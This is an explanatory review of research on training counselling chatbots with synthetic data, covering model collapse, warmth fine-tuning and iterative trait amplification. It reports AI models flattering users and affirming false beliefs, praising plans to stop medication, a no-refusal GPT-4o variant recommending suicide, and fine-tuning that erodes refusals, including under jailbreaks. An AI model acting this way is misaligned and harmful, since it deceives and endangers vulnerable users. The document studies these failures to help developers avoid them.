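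Correcting bad examples can also help more than deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an experiment with a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Researchers picked a quarter of the bad examples and either deleted them or replaced each with a corrected answer to the same question. Deletion made little measurable difference, which fits Paulo and colleagues' result for removing a random fifth. Replacement reduced the rate of emergent misalignment by about a third and improved answers to new medical questions. Rewording the examples while keeping the bad advice had no clear benefit, so the improvement seems to have come from the correct content.

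### Warmer wording

Developers usually want a counselling model to sound warm, and prompts for synthetic dialogues often specify a warm tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found both effects even when the training data contained no deliberate errors. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, after a first version was released in 2025.

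Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on the warmer replies and tested them on medical exam questions, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. In some tests, they added a sentence about the user's feelings or a false belief.

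| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. On medical questions alone, the increase was 8.6 points. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. (The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average in the results.)

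Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the main effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Simply instructing a model to be warm caused similar errors, though smaller and less consistent ones.

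This is good evidence that changing a model's style can unintentionally make it more agreeable. It is weaker evidence about counselling, where warmth is part of the job and many questions have no single correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice, but they didn't test therapy. They also fine-tuned the models on general conversations, so the study can't show what would happen with dialogues in which a counsellor is kind but challenges a client's belief. They suggest training on such examples, including replies from skilled therapists, but haven't tried it.

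The result for sadness is the most worrying for a mental health model, because its users are often sad. In Gong and colleagues' single-pass dialogues, half of the counsellor's turns were affirmation. Training on a dataset like this could plausibly encourage over-validation, even if each affirmation was reasonable when it was written.

### Traits that the data doesn't mention

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, and ask the copy for its favourite animal. The copy names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

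Two studies from 2026 disagree about what this means. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The vector subtly changes which random numbers the model writes, and a copy trained on those numbers learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the first model while it was writing, almost none of the preference transferred.

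Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. It was strongest when LoRA's add-on was of intermediate size, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test with a preference for wolves, the copy named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, and in 13% when the researchers left the prompt out. The original model named wolves in 9% of its answers.

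The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA, a low-rank training method, and the small add-on it trains could be learning a steering vector. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it is still relevant to counselling, since many developers use LoRA. But the effect can nearly vanish with a different system prompt, so it is unlikely to be a major source of bad advice.

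The generator and the trained model also need to be closely related, and in most experiments they start as the same model. Blank and colleagues argue that different models represent the same concept differently, so the traces one model leaves in its text have little effect on another. CACTUS doesn't meet this condition, because GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model on them. MAGneT comes much closer, because Mandal and colleagues used small Llama 3 models to write the sessions and trained small Llama 3 models on them. A model that writes the data for its own next round of training would also meet the condition.

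The trait that transfers may differ from the one the generator had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each generator one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and measured how training another model on its output changed the probability of all 30. In 75% of 900 cases, some other preference gained more than the original one. That preference was often related to the original. For example, training on output from a model that preferred emerald could strengthen the preference for green more than the preference for emerald. In all their experiments, the generator and the model trained on its output started from the same model.

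For counselling, the main concern is that a generator's tendency to over-validate might partly pass to a related model even after a developer removes every over-validating reply. None of the studies cited here tests this, and a liking for cats is much simpler than a habit of agreeing with clients. If the dialogues are unfiltered, ordinary copying of the replies would be enough to pass on the over-validation.

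### When human data does more damage

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new data is harmless. Several experiments suggest that human-written text has a stronger effect than synthetic text, so human-written data isn't automatically safer.

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) took a public set of about 15,000 general questions with human answers and had language models answer the same questions. They then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on either the human or the synthetic answers. To test safety, they sent the models 886 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and hacking, and a harder set that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Another Llama model scored each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (detailed and harmful). These are the averages for the smaller model.

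| Fine-tuning data | Plain harmful requests | Requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 2.46 |
| Human answers | 3.11 | 3.24 |
| Synthetic answers from one model | 1.27 | 3.54 |
| Synthetic answers from several models | 1.21 | 3.31 |

On plain requests, human data raised the smaller model's score by 1.93 points, while synthetic data raised it by an average of 0.06. For the larger model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.01. With jailbreaks, however, synthetic data no longer had an advantage for the smaller model. The models trained on synthetic data also wrote better answers, so their harmful replies could be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

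Schaffelder and Gatt's tentative explanation is that training on human text changes the model more than training on model-generated text does. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. For the smaller model, median perplexity was 1.32 on its own text, 2.60 on text from other small models and 7.04 on human text. Learning to produce text that the model predicts badly requires larger changes to it, which may overwrite superficial safety training.

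An experiment by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on human answers from the same public dataset, and then on the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on the human answers greatly increased the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. Training on its own answers had far less effect, and after one pass through the data the model was slightly safer. The training method was the same both times, so the content or form of the answers must have made the difference.

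They also trained five copies of the model on identical human data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the copies fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. A developer who compared two counselling datasets with one run each could mistake such variation for a real difference in safety.

Wang and colleagues tested an internal version of GPT-4o that had been trained to answer every request without refusing. It gave misaligned replies to 7% of their test questions, and in about half of these replies it recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human data raised the overall rate to as much as three times its original level, mostly with replies of the same types. No developer should use such a model for counselling, but the result shows that checking the dialogues isn't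 enough, because fine-tuning can worsen faults the starting model already has.

This does not mean that synthetic counselling dialogues are safer than real ones. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon is a different skill from noticing that a client may be suicidal, and the harmful requests Schaffelder and Gatt used included no category for self-harm. A model trained on synthetic dialogues could keep nearly all its refusals and still copy the premature advice in them. But developers who switch to real transcripts to improve the advice should retest whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

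### The missing test in counselling

None of the studies cited here varies the share of inappropriate replies in a counselling dataset while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of whole datasets, such as CACTUS with Psych8k, but the datasets differ in clients, length and style as well as advice. Wang and colleagues' health experiment used this design, but its faulty answers were factually wrong rather than inappropriate, and it mostly tested for malice.

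None of these studies traces harm to a real client back to synthetic training data. Such a link would be hard to establish even if the harm had occurred, because a dangerous reply could come from pretraining, later tuning, the system prompt or the synthetic dialogues, and an outsider would need access to the training data to tell them apart. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that training on synthetic dialogues is safe.

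Researchers could run a controlled test of how faulty advice affects a model by taking a few thousand clinician-approved dialogues and rewriting some replies so that the counsellor gives advice too early, over-validates or misses a hint of suicide. They would train the same model with 0%, 5% and 25% of the replies replaced, testing each fault separately and repeating the training several times for each share. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which would then rate full sessions with new clients. If giving advice too early in 5% of the training replies raised the share of the model's replies with the same fault by about 5 percentage points, simple copying would explain it. A much larger increase would mean that a small share of bad advice has a disproportionate effect.

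## What is lost when models train on their own outputs

A developer who has trained a counselling model on synthetic dialogues can have it write the next dataset, train a new model on that, and repeat. Over several rounds, the models tend to lose rare content from the original data and then decline in general quality, which researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) separates an early stage, in which rare content disappears, from a late one, in which the outputs lose the variety and structure of the original data. The early stage matters more for counselling because it can begin in the first round and the replies that keep a client safe are often rare.

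### How a rare reply disappears

Suppose a generator refers the client to a crisis service in a share *q* of its dialogues, and a developer samples *n* dialogues from it. Each dialogue lacks a referral with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that all of them lack one is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a model writes a referral in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and 1,000 of its replies are sampled at random as training data, the chance that the data contains no referral is about 37%. Suppose the next model reproduces each type of reply exactly as often as it appeared in the training data. If the data contained no referral, this model will never write one, and neither will any later model that learns only from its output.

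*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the same formula to words and proves that a rare item's frequency stays the same on average from one round to the next. The sample might contain two or three referrals instead of none, and the next model would then write them more often. But once the frequency reaches zero, it stays there. With 1,000 dialogues per round, the chance that the referral has disappeared is 37% after one round, 53% after two, 73% after five and 84% after ten. If the referral survives five rounds, it is on average nearly four times as common as it was at the start.

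Rare replies are more likely to be missing from a small dataset. A reply that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sessions on average would be missing 64% of the time from a set of 450 sessions, about as many as Mandal and colleagues used to train MAGneT. It would almost certainly be present in a set as large as CACTUS, which has 31,577 dialogues, but a 1-in-30,000 reply would still be missing 35% of the time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds it takes a model to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A reply that appears a hundred times should therefore last for many rounds, while one that appears once could disappear in the first.

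Most clients don't need a crisis referral, a direct question about suicide or a careful challenge to a delusion, but for the few who do, an ordinary supportive reply is no substitute. Losing these responses hardly changes a model's average scores. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's average error can stay stable while its error on unusual cases gets worse. If one dialogue in 1,000 calls for a referral, a model that misses every one loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. People who read a sample of the dialogues are also unlikely to notice, because there is no bad sentence to find.

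### How closely real models follow the formula

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the formula on two very different models. One was a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The other was OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, which Le fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, restarting from the original pretrained model each round. The table gives the share of rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) that remained in the training text, compared with the first round.

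| Real text added each round | Word model after 12 rounds | OPT-125m after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

For the word model, random sampling predicted the losses almost perfectly. For OPT-125m without real text, it predicted that 33% of the rare words would survive, but 59% did. Le thinks this is likely because the pretrained model had already learned many rare words and reintroduced them each time it was restarted. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a related effect in small neural networks that generate sequences. These networks give some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lose rare items more slowly than the formula predicts, but they also preserve spurious ones.

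A counselling model has much more knowledge from pretraining to draw on than OPT-125m had. It has probably seen thousands of crisis line numbers, so it could still give a referral after fine-tuning on dialogues that contain no referrals. The 37% is therefore the chance that the referral is missing from the data, not that the model becomes unable to give one. But fine-tuning makes other replies more likely where a referral belongs, so developers can't assume that the model will keep responding as it did before.

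### How errors add up

Missing replies are one of several sources of loss. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list three kinds of error that accumulate: sampling error, limits on what the model can represent, and flaws in how it learns. Each new model learns its predecessor's errors as if they were correct and adds its own.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, compare this to a random walk, in which each step starts wherever the last one ended. In their simplest example, each model only has to estimate an average. It draws samples from the previous model, whose outputs have a variance of 1, and takes their mean. After *t* rounds, the expected squared error is

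1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + … + 1/*n*ₜ,

where *n*₁ is the number of real samples in the first round and the other terms are the numbers of synthetic samples in later rounds. If every round uses the same number, *n*, the error is *t*/*n*, so it is ten times as large after ten rounds as after one. If the number doubles each round, the error never reaches more than twice its first value. In general, the samples have to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, and faster still if the estimates are biased.

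Xu, He and Cheng also consider a model that estimates how varied the data are. When every round uses the same number of samples, the estimated variety shrinks towards zero in practically every run, until the outputs are nearly identical. This can be very slow. Suresh and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples per round, so about 1,000 rounds with 1,000 samples.

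### Four rounds of clinical text

Experiments on medical text have found much faster losses. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, fine-tuned a model on real clinical documents and had it write synthetic ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic documents alone, and repeated this for four rounds. Because each round started from the original model, any decline came from the data and not from repeated training of a single model. Most of the text experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and one used the much larger Qwen3-8B.

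One dataset consisted of 790 hospital and clinic notes. In the last column, a higher perplexity means that the model predicts real notes worse.

| Text | Different medical terms | Different tokens | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 18,970 | 17 |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 464 | 18,258 | 81 |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 379 | 10,988 | 214 |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 303 | 7,494 | 440 |
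| Synthetic, round 4 | 222 | 5,850 | 787 |

In the first round, the notes lost 29% of their medical terms but only 4% of their overall vocabulary, so a developer who checked only how varied the language was would have seen little wrong. By the fourth round, two-thirds of the medical terms had gone.

The results for Qwen3-8B are an even clearer warning about such checks. On 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, its vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, as irrelevant words appeared. But terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and medication names became 69.1% less frequent. So the larger, newer model still lost specialist content, although it failed in a quite different way.

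In another experiment, a larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions for intensive care patients from their diagnoses and medication lists. Actionable guidance, such as when to take a medicine or return for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words. By the fourth round, the instructions contained nearly twice as much stock language ("it was a pleasure") as guidance, and hardly any of their content matched the patient's details. The researchers counted guidance by searching for set phrases, which would miss advice worded differently, but a fall of 85% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

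He and colleagues also trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays. Every round used the same 9,781 real X-rays, and only the reports in the training data were synthetic. The share of reports that declared no acute findings when the X-ray showed something serious rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often these reports mentioned a collapsed lung, so the 40.3% figure is best treated as approximate.

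Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, with one from each successive version of the model, until each was clinically acceptable. They didn't know which version each summary came from. They had to change 56.8% of the text from the version trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next, and an average of 87.6% from the last two. Their agreement was good (an ICC of about 0.7). The decline is clear, but even the version trained only on real summaries was poor, since the physicians changed more than half of its text.

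### Three remedies

The researchers tested three remedies on GPT-2, using 5,000 radiology reports per round. The first was to mix in real reports. After four rounds without any, perplexity on real reports was 211.5, about 39 times its starting value. It was 8.2 when a quarter of the reports were real, 6.8 with half and 6.2 with three-quarters, so most of the benefit came from the first quarter. But perplexity measures how well the model predicts real reports, not what it writes. The synthetic reports had a vocabulary of only 43 words with a quarter real data, no better than the 62 words with none, if the two counts are comparable.

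The second remedy was to generate more synthetic reports each round, rising to 25,000. He and colleagues conclude that this made the decline worse, because perplexity reached 346.6, compared with 211.5. That conclusion seems too strong, since the 211.5 figure had a standard deviation of 209, and the larger datasets kept slightly more vocabulary (84 words against 62) and more medical terms (30 against 18). The safer conclusion is that the extra volume was far from enough. Xu, He and Cheng's theory would not predict a cure either, because the number of reports grew only in proportion to the number of rounds.

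The third was to filter the data while keeping a quarter of it real. The researchers used an outside model to compare the reports, then kept the synthetic ones closest to real reports and favoured the least typical real ones. The vocabulary was 93 words, about twice that of unfiltered mixing, though perplexity barely changed.

Favouring unusual real reports was probably important. Le filtered the word model's output without adding any real text. Keeping a random half preserved 20% of the rare words after 12 rounds, but keeping the text that looked most likely, judged against a separate sample of real text, preserved only 2%. A filter that selects typical counselling dialogues could remove rare replies in the same way, even if every dialogue it keeps is good.

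### What carries over to counselling

None of these studies ran such a loop on counselling dialogues. The basic problem should carry over, because it depends on sampling and not on the subject. The drift towards generic text should carry over too. Riis shows that a simple language model loses long, distinctive phrases before it loses the words in them, and then falls back on shorter, more common patterns. The text stays fairly fluent but becomes more generic. In counselling, a reply about a client's dead brother might turn into a reply about grief, and then into one about difficult feelings. Synthetic dialogues would also start such a loop at a disadvantage, because many already have a narrow range of strategies and recovery patterns.

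Some developers give posts by real people to the generator, as Qiu and Lan did. Real client messages may not be enough to keep a counsellor's replies varied if the replies come from the previous model, since real X-rays didn't stop the reports from becoming almost identical.

The speed of the decline probably doesn't carry over to counselling models. Chance alone can't explain why the vocabulary of a set of more than 200,000 radiology reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200 in four rounds. The text-generation methods probably contributed a lot. GPT-2 could choose only among the 50 most likely tokens at each step, with a setting that favoured the most likely of those, and the X-ray model searched for the most probable report instead of sampling one. Both methods cut out rare wording every round. Le used neither restriction on OPT-125m, which kept more than half of its rare words through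 ten rounds. A counselling developer who used similarly restrictive settings could still see rapid losses.

Radiology reports are also short and repetitive, and GPT-2 wrote them from only an opening word. A counsellor's reply depends on what the client has just said, and developers can vary the clients. If they specify that 2% of clients are suicidal, those clients can't disappear from the dataset by chance, but the right response to them could still disappear.

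Counselling models can lose useful information even when they copy perfectly, because some of that information goes out of date. Le trained models on 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate, and the models gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. A model that learned from its predecessors' dialogues might keep recommending a helpline that had closed.

### The dispute over relevance

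He and colleagues threw away all the real data after the first round, which few developers would choose to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep it. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out original stories rose with every round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed the same or fell. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse when trained on an equally large collection that was entirely synthetic.

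They also proved the result for linear regression. If *E* is the error after the first round, replacing the data gives an error of *nE* after *n* rounds, while accumulating it gives

*E* (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²),

which can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64 times *E*. After ten rounds, the error is 10*E* with replacement and about 1.55*E* with accumulation. The reason is that the newest data make up only 1/*n* of the total in round *n*, so the noise they add has less and less influence, and squaring the error reduces it further.

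This is strong evidence that keeping the original data stops error from growing indefinitely, but weaker evidence that it preserves rare replies, because the researchers measured average error. When they trained image models on faces and accumulated the data, the later models still generated men and women but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. The "original" stories had also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accumulation keeps later models close to the first dataset, even if a model wrote it. A developer who starts with synthetic dialogues and keeps them all may therefore be preserving a poor guide to real counselling.

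Counselling developers may not be allowed to keep the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) notes that privacy rules can limit how long a company holds personal information, and studies training loops that use newly collected real data in each round instead. This can prevent collapse if the real data get enough weight. When each round has equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data in the paper's models is about 0.62, and simply pooling the two is never optimal. These are statistical models much simpler than a chatbot, and the method requires a steady supply of new sessions, which most counselling projects don't have.

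Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, go further and argue that researchers and journalists have exaggerated the threat. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, loss of variety and loss of rare data. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, showed collapse. They also calculated how long total collapse, in which only one possible output is left, would take under pure sampling. The number of rounds is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. For all the text on the web, this would mean trillions of models.

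Their argument is about pretraining on web-scale data, which is very different from fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogues. Even with a set that small, total collapse through sampling alone would take thousands of rounds. The loss of rare replies is the more relevant concern, because they can vanish in the first round. The two sides agree on this more than the title of the accumulation study suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that some rare real data will be lost, though they don't know how much or how quickly, and they warn that minority groups may suffer most.

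Many counselling models learn from another model's output rather than their own. For CACTUS, GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and a Llama model trained on them, with no further rounds. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves, for a range of statistical models, that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come only from stable sources. A fixed generator is such a source. The trained model can still miss whatever the generator's sample missed, and it will copy the generator's faults, but these losses compound only if someone trains another model on its output.

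Xie and Hu's August 2026 review is more pessimistic. They call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and generally irreversible. For mixed data, they describe a task-dependent upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data. They don't discuss Schaeffer and colleagues' objections, and "inevitable" is too strong for a model that learns once from a fixed generator. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, which is a much milder failure than losing the ability to write a sensible report.

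Xie and Hu recommend limiting synthetic data to 10% of the training set for medical and other safety-critical tasks. They cite no experiment for that number, and He and colleagues didn't test a mixture with less than 25% synthetic data. Most of the datasets in the counselling studies are entirely synthetic, so the limit would rule out nearly all of them, including those that developers use only once.

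## When faults grow from round to round

Training a model on its own dialogues could make its existing faults more common, as well as causing it to lose rare replies. If one reply in ten gives advice too early, the next model might do so in one reply in eight, and the model after that in one in six. Most experiments suggest that plain imitation rarely has this effect, because the new model shows a trait about as strongly as the previous one, or less strongly. Faults grow more reliably when a step in the process favours them, such as a generation method that always picks the most common reply or a judge that gives faulty replies higher scores.

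### Copying a habit or exaggerating it

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a simple example of the difference. In a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chooses the likelier label will label them all nurses. If people post those labels online and a later model learns from them, the later model's training data will contain too many nurses. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time will mislabel more individuals but preserve the overall proportion.

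The same could happen in counselling. Suppose counsellors respond to a certain kind of message with advice 60% of the time and with a question 40%. A generator that always writes the most common type of reply will give advice every time, so its dialogues will contain no examples of answering such a message with a question for a model to train on.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's outputs stays within a small amount, δ, of the bias in its training data. In their set-up, a developer keeps all the earlier data and adds *m* new human examples and *k* examples from the latest model in each round. They prove that if δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's bias will never differ from the bias in the original human data by more than

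[(*m* + *k*) / *m*] × δ,

however many rounds there are. The limit is the error from one round of training, multiplied by the total number of new examples for each new human one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of human counsellors' replies give premature advice and each round of training can add at most 3 percentage points to the share in its data. The share can then rise to at most 30% if one in five new dialogues comes from human counsellors, or 21% if half do.

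If there are no new human examples, *m* is 0 and the formula sets no limit. Even then, the bias might grow only slowly if the developer kept all the old data, because each new batch would be a smaller part of the total. If the developer replaced the whole dataset every round, each round could add another δ. The proof also assumes that the inputs stay the same from round to round, which may not be true of synthetic dialogues, because a simulated client's messages depend partly on what the counsellor says.

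Taori and Hashimoto's experiments show how much the first error matters. In one, an image classifier accurately learned that half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 points. In another, a model labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In one group of activities, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when it labelled half, so most of the exaggeration was present before feedback began. The share labelled as men rose in the same way for activities with mostly men.

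In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed half-finished sentences from the web and generated four out of five new examples in each round. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more likely words, with beam search, which looks for the most probable whole continuation. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the limit the researchers had calculated, probably because they had estimated δ from the first model alone and beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

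Beam search made some faults worse but reduced toxicity. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling. With beam search it fell to 11.5%, because the first model was already less toxic than its data. A counselling developer who used a similar method could therefore get fewer rude replies but more of whatever advice the model gives most often.

### Seven traits over many rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested newer models on questions much closer to counselling. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.) They gave models one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious belief in luck, a mystical style they called bliss, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and misalignment, which came from examples of risky financial advice.

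The researchers gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This seeded model then answered questions about personal dilemmas, including problems with work, health and life decisions. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had the new model write the next set, and repeated the process.

GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's, so a slower increase would not have counted.

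Most traits stayed about the same or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss trait kept roughly its original strength, and in another set of runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. When traits did grow, small changes to the setup could stop the growth. The belief in luck grew when the seeded model had learned from 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 examples it faded almost completely by the sixth round. When it grew, the final answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis, which any developer would have noticed.

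Sycophancy is the trait most relevant to over-validation, and its failures were harder to spot. It grew strongly in a few combinations of settings, in both a small Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Some test questions came from users who had stopped taking their medication because they felt fine, or who wanted to try essential oils instead of surgery. Models that had become more sycophantic called these plans brave or inspiring and never advised against them. Their praise became repetitive but remained fluent.

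The researchers then reran cases in which a trait had grown. When they kept the seeded model and changed only the random seeds of the later rounds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, including 5 of 40 for sycophancy. When they retrained the seeded model as well, it grew in only 1 of 170. The second figure probably understates how often traits grow, because a retrained model often failed to pick up the trait at all. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples turned a model that barely showed the trait into one that showed it clearly.

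A second set of experiments imitated pretraining on web text at a very small scale. Four models wrote free-form documents from neutral opening phrases, and fresh copies of the models trained on those documents. The researchers tested only bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia this way, because the other traits made little sense in documents. A trait grew in 12 of 270 runs (about 4%). In the clearest examples, the trait grew when each round used 30 documents but stayed level or faded with 50.

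These results are fairly encouraging for developers who fine-tune on thousands of dialogues, since most of the growth occurred with tiny datasets. But a fault that persists for 20 rounds is still a serious problem. The experiments used single questions and traits that were easy to recognise, so they provide less evidence about faults of timing, which a rater may notice only by reading a whole session.

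### Why preference training was different

Roe and colleagues got different results when they used DPO. In each round, the chosen replies came from the latest model and the rejected replies came from the original one. The team tested luck, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy on a small Qwen model, with 40 to 160 pairs of replies per round.

In the continual version, each round started from the previous round's model. Luck and bliss grew reliably across a wide range of settings, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became much shorter. The traits also grew reliably when the rejected replies came from the model of two rounds earlier instead of the original model.

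When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset for each round, and there the traits stopped growing after the second round. The paper's conclusion that restarting "eliminates" amplification is therefore slightly too strong, but restarting clearly reduced it.

The likely explanation is that fine-tuning gives a new model a fixed target, its predecessor's answers, and the new model usually falls a little short of it. Continual DPO instead trains a model to be more like its predecessor and less like the original, then starts the next round from the resulting model, so small changes in the same direction can add up.

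Continuing from the previous model doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make faults grow. Roe and colleagues also tried it with ordinary fine-tuning for hopelessness, but it made little difference to the overall pattern. When they tried it with document training, they found no amplification. The consistent preference for one side appears to matter too.

The main limitation is that the researchers assumed raters always prefer the newer model's replies, so the experiment shows the effect of such a preference but not whether real raters have it. They suggest sycophancy as a natural candidate, since users may consistently like agreement, but they didn't include it in the DPO tests. Warmth is another plausible candidate in counselling. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, training models on warmer replies made them more likely to affirm false beliefs, even without repeated rounds.

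### A gender gap that widened

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that a subtler fault grew more consistently. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions, with equal numbers from each. Then, for five rounds, they had the model write biographies and trained on its output.

In seeded generation, the model was given the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it was given three real biographies and wrote a new one. The researchers also compared continuing from the latest model in each round with restarting from an earlier one.

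To measure bias, they had each model read real biographies and choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the 28 differences into one gap, in percentage points. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. The last row of the table shows a model that kept training on the same human biographies.

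| Training text | Gap at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, continuing | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, continuing | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Seeded, restarting | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, restarting | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
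| Human text, continuing | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |

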